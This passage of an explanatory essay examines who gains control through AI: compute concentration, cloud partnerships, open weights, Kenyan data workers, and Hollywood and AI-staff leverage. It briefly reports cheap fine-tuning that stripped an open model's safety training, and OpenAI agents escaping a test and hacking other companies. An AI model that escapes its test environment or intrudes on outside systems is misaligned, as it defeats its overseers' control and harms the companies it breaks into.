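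Even the extended index applies only to competitors. A cloud company and an AI developer are supplier and customer, so the index may not rise when one buys a stake in the other. The index also doesn't change when a chipmaker promises all of next year's output to its two biggest customers. Everyone's share may stay the same for months, even though the other customers have lost their chance to grow.

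Some suppliers invest in their customers, and some customers can acquire stakes in their suppliers. In October 2025 the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares as OpenAI bought its chips. A month later, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Money that a supplier invests in a customer can return to the supplier as sales.

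Reiko Aoki's *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026) proposes a dashboard of measures instead of a single number. It covers market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. The last two relate more closely to control, because a supplier has less power over a developer that can switch to another. But Aoki lets the weights on these measures vary between technologies and over time, so two regulators who chose different weights could reach opposite conclusions about the same market.

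### Control without a merger

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined some of these arrangements, including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in a January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The FTC had used its legal powers to demand information from all five companies, so its staff could read contracts that were not public.

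In these deals, the cloud company invests in the developer, and the developer agrees to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The developer gets compute, sometimes at a discount, and the cloud company gets equity or a share of revenue. The cloud company may also get exclusive rights, a right to be consulted on some decisions or some control over them, and access to the developer's models and confidential information.

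FTC staff thought this could make it harder for other companies to get chips and engineers, and more expensive for the developers to switch cloud providers. The cloud companies might also learn the secrets of businesses they compete with, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build their own models. The staff described these as possible effects and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days later, dissented from part of the report.

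A contractual right shows that a company could influence its partner, but the extent of that influence becomes clear only when they disagree. In October 2025, Microsoft weakened its position in one respect by giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with compute, as part of a deal that left it with about 27% of OpenAI. This made OpenAI freer to use other suppliers, but OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

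Developers would depend less on cloud providers if they owned their chips. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning chips, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Anthropic would then need cloud providers less, but its hardware would come from Google, which is both a shareholder and a competitor.

British and European regulators have acted since the FTC report, mostly on cloud computing in general. The CMA decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It accepted that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's policy, but found that this had not become control. In July it recommended an investigation into whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules in the British cloud market, and in November the European Commission opened investigations into the same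 two companies' cloud services. None of these actions undid a partnership. The CMA's decision shows how a company can gain influence in stages without taking the one step that would let a regulator intervene.

### Barr's warning

People in AI ethics worry about who owns compute because the owners can choose what AI is for, as Kasy argued about the means of prediction. People in AI safety worry that this ownership might one day give a few companies control of systems far more capable than anyone else's. Economists have a related concern about income.

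US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr set out that concern at Yale on 12 November 2026, in his *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. AI depends on data, computing power and constant model improvements, which all favour large companies. Barr said that "the extent of the advantage possessed by AI leaders may prove to be unprecedented", as Asianet Newsable reported in *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. Large businesses could afford to keep investing in AI and would grow, while smaller ones lost market share. More of the nation's income would then go to owners and less to workers.

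The argument involves two kinds of concentration. A few AI companies might dominate the supply of AI, and a few large customers might come to dominate industries such as retail, banking or law because they can afford the best models. Competition between AI developers could prevent the first without preventing the second if those models remained expensive to use.

Barr was describing a possibility. According to ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, he also said that "vigorous competition" had kept access to AI "fairly broad" so far, and that small businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. In July, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), he had said that workers on low and middle incomes might gain the most.

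Barr's figures do not show that AI has already had the effect he fears. The share of American national income that goes to workers fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after decades between 60 and 65%. But the decline began in 2001, long before the present boom, and Barr accepts that measurement problems explain part of it. Unequal income is also different from control over compute. A pension fund that owns shares in Nvidia makes money from the boom but cannot tell the company who should get its chips.

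### Why a few suppliers are easier to govern

Some safety researchers see an advantage in the narrow supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms. Big data centres are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, and sellers can refuse to supply a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm without leaving a customs record. Because few companies make advanced chips, a government needs the cooperation of only a handful.

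The EU already uses compute as a warning sign. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model presumptively poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the developer has to notify the European Commission. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations of the relevant kind per second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the threshold is equivalent to

10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds of work by one chip

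or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. A cloud company would notice a customer who rented that many. It could report the customer, as banks report large cash payments, without reading the customer's data.

Sastry and his co-authors suggest using computing power to make AI development visible, direct resources towards beneficial uses, and enforce rules. For instance, a government might keep a register of advanced chips or build limits into the hardware. They warn that these measures could themselves invade privacy and concentrate power, and they want them limited to very large-scale computing. The measures could also become less effective as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation.

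The physicist Anthony Aguirre would go further and impose hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he fears that superhuman AI could disempower most of humanity by moving economic activity into systems run by "a handful of giant companies". But he also thinks that concentration in the chip industry makes the caps enforceable, because only a few companies make the specialised hardware.

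These positions are compatible because they concern different points in the supply chain. Inspectors need a bottleneck, but it can be in chip manufacturing while hundreds of cloud companies and developers compete further down. Oversight can also cover many companies, as it does with the thousands of banks that have to report suspicious payments. If a competition authority broke up a cloud company, the inspectors' work would be somewhat harder, but they could still trace where the chips came from. A policy that created many new chip manufacturers would weaken this oversight much more.

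### Where the remedies conflict

The conflict is sharper over developers. Competition authorities generally want more of them, because rivalry lowers prices and gives customers more choice. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about this rivalry, since a company that fears losing may skip safety tests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. A competition lawyer could see that as an agreement between rivals not to compete.

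Joint restraint could also protect the companies that practise it. Critics say a slowdown among the largest developers could consolidate those companies' power just as others are trying to catch up, Allyn reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). The effect would depend on how the restraint is designed. A limit on the largest training runs would mainly restrict the leading companies and let others narrow the gap, while an expensive licence for every developer would keep small companies out.

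Leaving the market alone could concentrate it too. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that hyperscalers were on course to spend $770 billion on new equipment and buildings in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Few newcomers can match that. If the spending proves excessive, the strongest companies may survive and buy the rest. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, compares this danger to the railway busts and urges regulators to act before a bust happens.

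Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. A small number of developers is easier to inspect, but if one of them keeps its best model for itself or for a few officials, the model may help them seize power. Regulators could set rules on who must have access to such a model without increasing the number of companies that can build one.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. Publishing weights is a good test of the two camps' remedies because it lets more people use AI without giving everyone the ability to build it.

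Publishing a model gives users independence from its developer. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to the developer, who cannot later raise the price or withdraw the model. Researchers can examine it without permission. Publishing models also limits how long a developer can keep an advantage. Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on a broad index of capabilities, according to Epoch AI. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two of OpenAI's closed models.

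Open weights do little to spread compute. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80, so a user needs at least 13 of them just to load the model. Many users will rent them from a cloud company, so some of the power the developer gives up may go to Amazon or Microsoft. The developer still decides whether to publish its next model, and most users could not afford to train a replacement.

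The added risk is misuse. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. It loses all these safeguards once others have the weights, and nobody can recall the copies they have downloaded. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained an open model from Meta for less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in one of their tests.

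A model that answers a dangerous question does not necessarily make an attack more likely, because the answer may already be in a library. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) asks how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and the internet. It found too little evidence to answer this for most kinds of misuse. The question is still the right one, but models have become much more capable since, so the lack of evidence in 2024 is no reason to be confident that the added risk is small now.

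A lag of four months makes the decision more urgent. If a closed model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and open models stayed on their present course, governments might have about four months to prepare before anyone could download something similar. The lag for this skill could be longer or shorter, because the index averages many abilities. Even if open weights are harmless for most purposes and valuable to Barr's small businesses, they might be unacceptable for a model with that skill. Judging each release by what the model can do makes more sense than being for or against open weights in general.

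### The six questions for compute

1. Who gains control? The hyperscalers, Nvidia and the few companies that make its chips. Governments could gain too, if they use the supply of chips to regulate AI.
2. Over whom? Developers that rent compute, and the businesses and public bodies that depend on their models. People who live near data centres may also lose some say over local land and water.
3. By what means? The owners can refuse to supply compute, raise its price or attach conditions. They can also buy stakes in their customers.
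4. How much, compared with no AI? The five hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose by eight percentage points in under two years. That measures ownership, and nobody has shown how much it changed developers' decisions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also dominated cloud computing before the AI boom.
5. Can those affected refuse or contest it? A rich developer can use several clouds or buy its own chips. A small business can download an open model, but may have to run it on a hyperscaler's machines.
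6. Can it be reversed? Contracts expire and regulators can force companies to sell their stakes, but a rival chip factory takes years to build. Publishing a model's weights is permanent.

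## Data workers in Kenya and the charge of empire

AI models learn to recognise threats and descriptions of child abuse from examples that people have labelled, and AI companies often hire contractors in poorer countries to do the labelling. Critics compare the industry to a colonial empire, and the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI and moderated Facebook are among their main examples.

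### Labelling text for OpenAI

GPT-3, OpenAI's model before ChatGPT, sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text because it had learned from the internet. OpenAI wanted a detector to filter such text out of ChatGPT's answers and future training data. The detector had to learn from labelled examples, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

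About three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. A quota of 250 would leave about two minutes for each passage, and some passages were more than 1,000 words long.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74, and said that the $12.50 also covered its infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Some of the difference went to the Kenyan state in tax, so Sama's profit can't be calculated from these figures, but the workers' pay was a small part of the cost. The contracts were worth about $200,000, or 16,000 hours at $12.50. Doubling everyone's take-home pay would have cost at most $32,000 more, before tax. A year later, OpenAI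 was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that its staff could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, and that OpenAI had understood workers could turn down any task without penalty. Four interviews cannot show how common the harm was, but the contracts and payslips are good evidence of what was paid.

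In February 2022 Sama began a second project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. According to a billing document, some showed child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early.

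Managers told the text labellers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such material. The workers answered that they were supporting their families with the job. Most moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for working with explicit content, and the rest lost their jobs. The workers had no say in the decision, which may have protected their health but also cost them money.

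### The Facebook moderators in court

From 2019 to 2023, Sama also employed people in Nairobi to review Facebook posts from across Africa. They described spending hours at a time watching videos of children being molested and women being killed, without enough counselling, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Facebook's owner, Meta, says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and to provide trained support on site. Sama has said it offered unlimited mental health support and four times the local minimum wage.

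Whether the claim about wages is true depends on which minimum wage Sama meant, because Kenya has no universal one. The minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time of the OpenAI project. Four times that is $6.08, far above the $3.74 after tax that Sama gave as the most an OpenAI labeller could earn. Sama may have paid its moderators more or compared their pay with the minimum for a lower-paid group, but the claim is hard to believe for all its sensitive work.

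Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleges that Sama sacked him for trying to form a union. A group of moderators, now numbering about 185, sued in March 2023 after losing their jobs. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports their allegation that they were blacklisted when Facebook moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. They want $1.6 billion in compensation. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) lists human trafficking, modern slavery and union-busting among their accusations.

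Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no activities there and did not employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024, but also refused to make the companies keep paying the workers until the case ended. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its expected rulings, and in April it ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presents the April order as a victory for the workers, though it was a procedural one. The case was before the court again on 19 October. None of these rulings settles whether Meta or Sama acted unlawfully.

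Companies can move this work elsewhere. In April 2026 Meta ended another large contract with Sama in Nairobi, and Sama gave notice to 1,108 people. The Associated Press does not attribute this to the lawsuits, but workers and politicians could see how many jobs depended on one foreign customer.

### A law about who can be sued

Less than two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, Kenya's Senate received a bill with new rules for outsourcing. President William Ruto told Sama in December 2024 that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". According to Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026), the National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and Ruto had not yet signed it in late September.

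The bill does not do what Ruto promised. According to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), contractors such as Sama must answer workers' claims even if another company benefits from the work, which in effect frees that company, for instance Meta, from liability. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes the same idea as a possible protection for workers, because a contractor could no longer blame its client. Both descriptions could be right, since workers would know whom to sue, but that company would have less money than Meta and less influence over what moderators have to watch.

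According to Kenyans.co.ke, the bill's sponsor said businesses had asked for the changes to make Kenya more attractive to investors. Workers' organisations object that their own government has taken the investors' side. In The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, the heads of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers and the Africa Tech Workers Movement ask for changes to three of the bill's clauses. Another group of digital workers tried to stop the bill in court, but a judge ruled in June that they could not challenge it before it became law.

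### Three theories of empire

The sociologist Nick Couldry and the media scholar Ulises Mejias start from data rather than wages. In *Data colonialism* (2018), they argue that data is not found in nature, although businesses like to call it the new oil. A company first has to arrange daily life so that it leaves a record, for example by getting people to talk to their friends through an app. The company then treats the record as its own. Couldry and Mejias compare this with the way colonial powers appropriated land and resources. Because colonial seizure helped make industrial capitalism possible, they expect the appropriation of data to prepare the way for a new economic order, though they think it is too early to describe that order.

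The theory of data colonialism applies wherever people are online, so it covers a Facebook user in London as much as one in Nairobi. It has less to do with Sama's employees, who sold their labour for a wage. Citing the Kenyan case as proof of data colonialism confuses buying labour with taking data.

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) offers a theory that fits the workers better. Two of the three were at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind when they wrote it. The paper begins with "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. A former colony may still be poorer and have weaker labour laws than the country that once ruled it, and companies can take advantage of both. The paper calls the centres of power metropoles and the places that depend on them peripheries, and concludes that a discussion of AI and inequality is incomplete without this history.

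The consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its political software on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because both countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain, where it was based. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would be unacceptable at home. They propose that developers design systems with the affected communities and learn from them. They also concede that data labelling can bring economic development, and that dividing the world into metropoles and peripheries can oversimplify it.

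In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao argues that companies such as OpenAI are empires because they claim other people's resources, labour and knowledge and justify it by promising progress for everyone, as European empires did with their civilising mission. Drilled, a climate news outlet, summarises the book as a charge that OpenAI's leaders seek imperial as well as corporate power. OpenAI does describe its purpose as progress for everyone. When Perrigo asked about the Kenyan labellers, its spokesperson began with the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

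### Water in Cerrillos

Hao's examples include Cerrillos, a community near Santiago, Chile, where residents have spent years resisting a data centre that Google proposed in 2019. Hao originally wrote in the book that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as Cerrillos's whole population of about 88,000.

That was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Hao (2025) explains that a Chilean government document gave the residents' water use in litres when the figures were really in cubic metres. A little arithmetic exposes the mistake, since the uncorrected figure leaves each resident with about a sixth of a litre per day. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, raised the problem, and Hao thanked him and corrected the book. The new comparison is

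169 litres per second × 31,536,000 seconds = 5.33 billion litres a year for the data centre

against 5.10 billion litres for the residents in 2019, a ratio of 1.05.

Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, gives a ratio of only 0.22 and says the data centre would account for 3% of the municipal water system. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the 169 litres per second, the most Google would be allowed to draw. Masley's lower figure is probably a better guide to how much water residents would lose in an ordinary year. Hao keeps the maximum because there is no agreed way to discount it and companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, has applied to raise the limit at three data centres in Spain by 48%.

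The permitted maximum also matters to a question about control, because Google could take that much water without asking anyone again. But the correction removes the most shocking evidence for Hao's claim about water. Residents could reasonably fight a facility that might use as much water as the local population, just as they could fight a factory or a large farm. Their strongest complaint would be about who approved the permit and whether they could refuse it, and that complaint doesn't depend on a thousandfold difference.

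### How well the comparison fits

The comparison with empire highlights where decisions are made. OpenAI chose the categories of harmful text, and when a labeller in Nairobi could not tell whether a story counted as sexual violence, she had to ask OpenAI's researchers, whose answer does not appear in the document Perrigo saw. Most of the value also went elsewhere, since the labellers earned an hourly wage and had no share in ChatGPT. A few American companies own chips and data centres, which adds to this imbalance.

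The Kenyan case does not involve conquest. Nobody forced Kenya to admit Sama or Meta, and the government courts such companies. Business Day counted at least twelve meetings, agreements and other dealings between the government and large technology companies since 2023. A law of May 2026 lets a minister offer incentives to investors in new technology cities, according to ENS's *Kenya In Brief* (2026). Defenders of the theory could reply that empires often ruled through local elites. But Kenyans, unlike colonial subjects, can vote their government out. Many of the agreements are hidden from them, though the reasons may have as much to do with Kenyan politics as with foreign power.

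The workers also took the jobs voluntarily, at least in the ordinary sense. Those who objected when Sama cancelled the OpenAI contracts evidently preferred the work to their alternatives, which is a serious objection to the view that the workers would have been better off if OpenAI had never hired them. However, the former Facebook moderators allege trafficking and forced labour, which puts their consent in dispute, and part of the case is about whether recruiters told them enough about the job. Even workers who knew what the job involved did not thereby agree to poor counselling or to being dismissed for joining a union.

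A simpler explanation is that companies send unpleasant work to places where wages are low and workers are easy to replace. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many data workers live in former colonies. Most of the world's poor do too, so this alone cannot show that colonial history matters. A better test would compare equally poor countries with different colonial histories, to see whether companies send them different work or pay their workers differently.

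Pettit's idea of domination covers much of what the critics object to, and it applies even where there is no empire. If Meta can end a thousand jobs by cancelling a contract, and nobody can hold it accountable for how the workers were treated, the workers depend on its goodwill. Colonial history may help explain how Kenya came to be in a weak position, but the workers would have the same claim against Meta without that history.

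Kenya's courts have resisted this dependence more than its president has. Besides the moderators' cases, the High Court agreed to hear a claim by two Ethiopians that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. Meta had argued that its terms of service required such disputes to be heard in an American court. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that the judges relied on the fact that Facebook's posts were being reviewed in Nairobi when the case began. Outsourcing had helped Meta keep its distance from the moderators, but it also gave a Kenyan court a reason to claim authority over the company.

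### The six questions for data work in Kenya

1. Who gains control? OpenAI and Meta, which decide what work they need and can end a contract. Sama controls hiring, pay and counselling but depends on its clients.
2. Over whom? Labellers and moderators. American companies also gain influence over Kenya's government, which wants the jobs they bring, so control shifts between countries as well as between firms and workers.
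3. By what means? The companies work through a contractor, dispute the authority of local courts and can take their business elsewhere.
4. How much, compared with no AI? Nobody has measured it. Without AI there would have been no text to label for ChatGPT, and the workers would have escaped the harm but lost the wages. Facebook would still need moderators, perhaps more of them.
5. Can those affected refuse or contest it? They can resign, and they can sue, though Motaung has been in court since 2022. The new law may leave future workers with only the contractor to sue.
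6. Can it be reversed? Kenya could make clients liable again, at the risk of losing contracts. Psychological harm may last long after a contract ends.

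## Screenwriters and AI company staff as a check on AI

The Kenyan moderators had little to bargain with, because Meta could move their work to another contractor. Workers who are harder to replace have had more success limiting what their employers do with AI. In 1952 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term "countervailing power" for an organised group's ability to limit a stronger actor, as a union does when it bargains with a large employer. Hollywood's screenwriters used this power to win rules on AI in 2023. Staff at technology companies have mostly relied on open letters, with mixed results.

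### The 2023 strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates a single contract with the big studios, which bargain together as the AMPTP. In the spring of 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Guild proposed that studios could not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, that AI text could not count as source material, and that nobody could train AI on scripts written under the contract. According to a WGA status sheet (2023), the studios rejected all three proposals and offered annual meetings about technology.

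The writers were worried about pay, because a studio pays much less for a revision than for an original script. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) describes their fear that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire writers only to revise them. Mike Schur, a television writer on the Guild's bargaining committee, feared that the studios might go further and just say "we don't need you" before the next negotiations in 2026.

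The writers stopped work on 2 May. ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023) reported that by August the studios were promising that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI had written part of a script. The Guild turned that offer down too, and ended the strike after 148 days with detailed rules on AI.

The studios went from offering annual meetings to accepting binding rules in under five months, which is good evidence that the strike worked. Hollywood's actors had also been on strike since July, however, so the pressure did not come from the writers alone. The AI rules may also have been easier to concede than money. The Guild estimated that its original proposals would cost $429 million a year and the studios' offer $86 million, while the AI rules mainly meant giving up savings the studios had not yet made.

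### What the writers' contract permits and forbids

*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the full clause. A studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI draft to work from must tell her that AI produced it and must ignore the draft when deciding her pay and credit.

Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the clause, a studio could generate a bad screenplay with AI for almost nothing, hire a writer to fix it and save $60,000. With the clause, the studio owes her the full $100,000 and a supplement for writing without assigned material, so it gains nothing by calling her work a rewrite.

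A studio also cannot require a writer to use ChatGPT or a similar program to write a script. She may choose to use one if the studio agrees, and the result then counts as her own writing. The studio can still make her use AI that does not write, such as a plagiarism checker.

The Guild makes the clause sound stronger than it is by summarizing it as a rule that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". The contract defines literary material as the work of a writer, and the clause adds that AI is not a writer, but nothing in the clause stops a studio from generating a script. The clause does stop the studio from hiring a writer at a discount afterwards, so it addresses the fear of cheap rewrites well. It addresses Schur's fear poorly, because it protects writers only as long as studios need them.

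The pay rule covers only AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited, so a studio might also evade it by putting an AI story online and then assigning it as source material. The studios agreed not to publish AI text for this purpose, but the Guild would have to prove that a studio had done so.

### Training on scripts

The writers did not get their ban on training. In 2023 both sides reserved their rights, which left the Guild free to argue in court that training on scripts is unlawful. It has since supported lawsuits brought by others. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026) lists two briefs the Guild joined in October 2026 in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

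The 2026 contract requires a studio to notify the Guild in writing if it licenses scripts for AI training, and to meet the Guild on request to discuss the licence and any payment for writers. The Guild cannot veto the licence. According to the agreement text published by the WGA, the duty applies only to paid licences for outside companies that train publicly available commercial systems to create new material. A studio that trained its own model, or licensed scripts to an affiliate, would not have to notify anyone under this provision.

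TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the studios did not want to set any payment for AI licences in this round. The Guild was also in a weaker bargaining position than in 2023. Its health fund was short of money, partly because the industry had shrunk and employed fewer writers. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the negotiators accepted a four-year contract to get the increases the fund needed. These AI rules will therefore stay in force until May 2030 unless the studios agree to reopen them.

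Other Hollywood unions got different terms in 2026. According to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), a producer who wants an AI-generated performer in a role that a person would otherwise play must first bargain with the actors' union. This requirement addresses more directly whether a studio may replace someone, although it doesn't give the union a veto.

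### Demands that cost technology companies something

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's AI to help analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google lost business as a result, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Google dropped its promise about weapons in 2025.

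In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees made a similar demand, urging the companies to resist Pentagon pressure for looser limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time and could have lost contracts by agreeing to the demand.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let them go public without punishment if those channels failed. Until a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they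 criticised the company. It dropped the practice after press reports.

Ordinary whistleblower laws are poorly suited to AI because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and a dangerous model may be legal. California has partly filled this gap since January 2026 by barring developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. However, the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it does not give them a right to tell a journalist.

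### A request that employers welcomed

Another letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July and soon had more than 1,200 signatures from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and smaller companies. The signatories believe AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. They ask the American government to back international work on the technical tools and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

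The AI workers do not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use only if a slowdown becomes necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the wording far too mild. He compared it to engineers who fear that a bridge will collapse but announce that the bridge could greatly improve commutes.

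OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed it. This was not much of a concession, since a month earlier Anthropic had called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and had argued that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead.

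Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both held back. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to stop on its own, so its support for the letter is weak evidence that its staff have any power over the company.

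Most staff did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an informal count from the first evening, according to which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the employee totals came from LinkedIn. Senior people were much more likely to sign than the average employee.

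By early December the companies had taken some steps of their own. In September Amodei urged the industry to slow down until safety research caught up. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully kept this promise, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. He reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after their initial training, and proposed that companies use this measure to track the pace of progress.

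The letter may not have caused any of this. A week before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI paused some of its training as a result, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, began to talk about pacing too.

The American government seems to have had other priorities. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The declaration proposes five working groups on subjects such as adopting AI and protecting supply chains, but none on pacing.

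### Where leverage comes from

The writers had an advantage mainly because they could withhold work that nobody else could do well enough. Uber's drivers can also stop work, but the app quickly finds replacements unless most of them stop together. Google's staff had some of the writers' advantage in 2018, when good AI researchers were scarce and could easily find another job.

A shared contract also helped because all the big studios accepted the same AI rules, so none lost out to a rival by agreeing to them. The rules also bind writers who would have taken a cheap rewrite. The AI staff want the government to give their industry something similar because they have no common contract to secure it.

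AI companies may not be free to make such a deal among themselves. American law largely exempts unions from antitrust rules, so writers can agree to strike, but rival companies that agree to develop AI more slowly might break those rules. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers companies legal advice about this risk.

Staff who cannot stop the work can still embarrass their employer by speaking out. A warning from a company's own researcher is hard to dismiss as ignorance. When employees resigned from Google, the company also had to worry about recruiting others like them. Legal protection makes speaking out less risky, but whistleblowers mainly supply information, and someone else, such as a regulator or a court, has to act on it.

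### How AI can weaken that leverage

A strike is less of a threat if AI can do the strikers' work. If a studio loses $10 million for every week that its writers are on strike, and AI becomes able to do 60% of their work, the loss falls to $4 million a week. The writers' union may still have the same contract and the same number of members, but it will find it harder to get a better contract.

The effect can reverse when AI does only some of the steps in a job. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI could do 80 of them almost instantly. The project now takes only the 20 hours that people still have to do. If those people stop for an hour, they hold up a twentieth of the project instead of a hundredth. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in June 2026. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and the wait for people to check code had become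 the main limit on speed. A walkout by the people who check the code could have been very disruptive.

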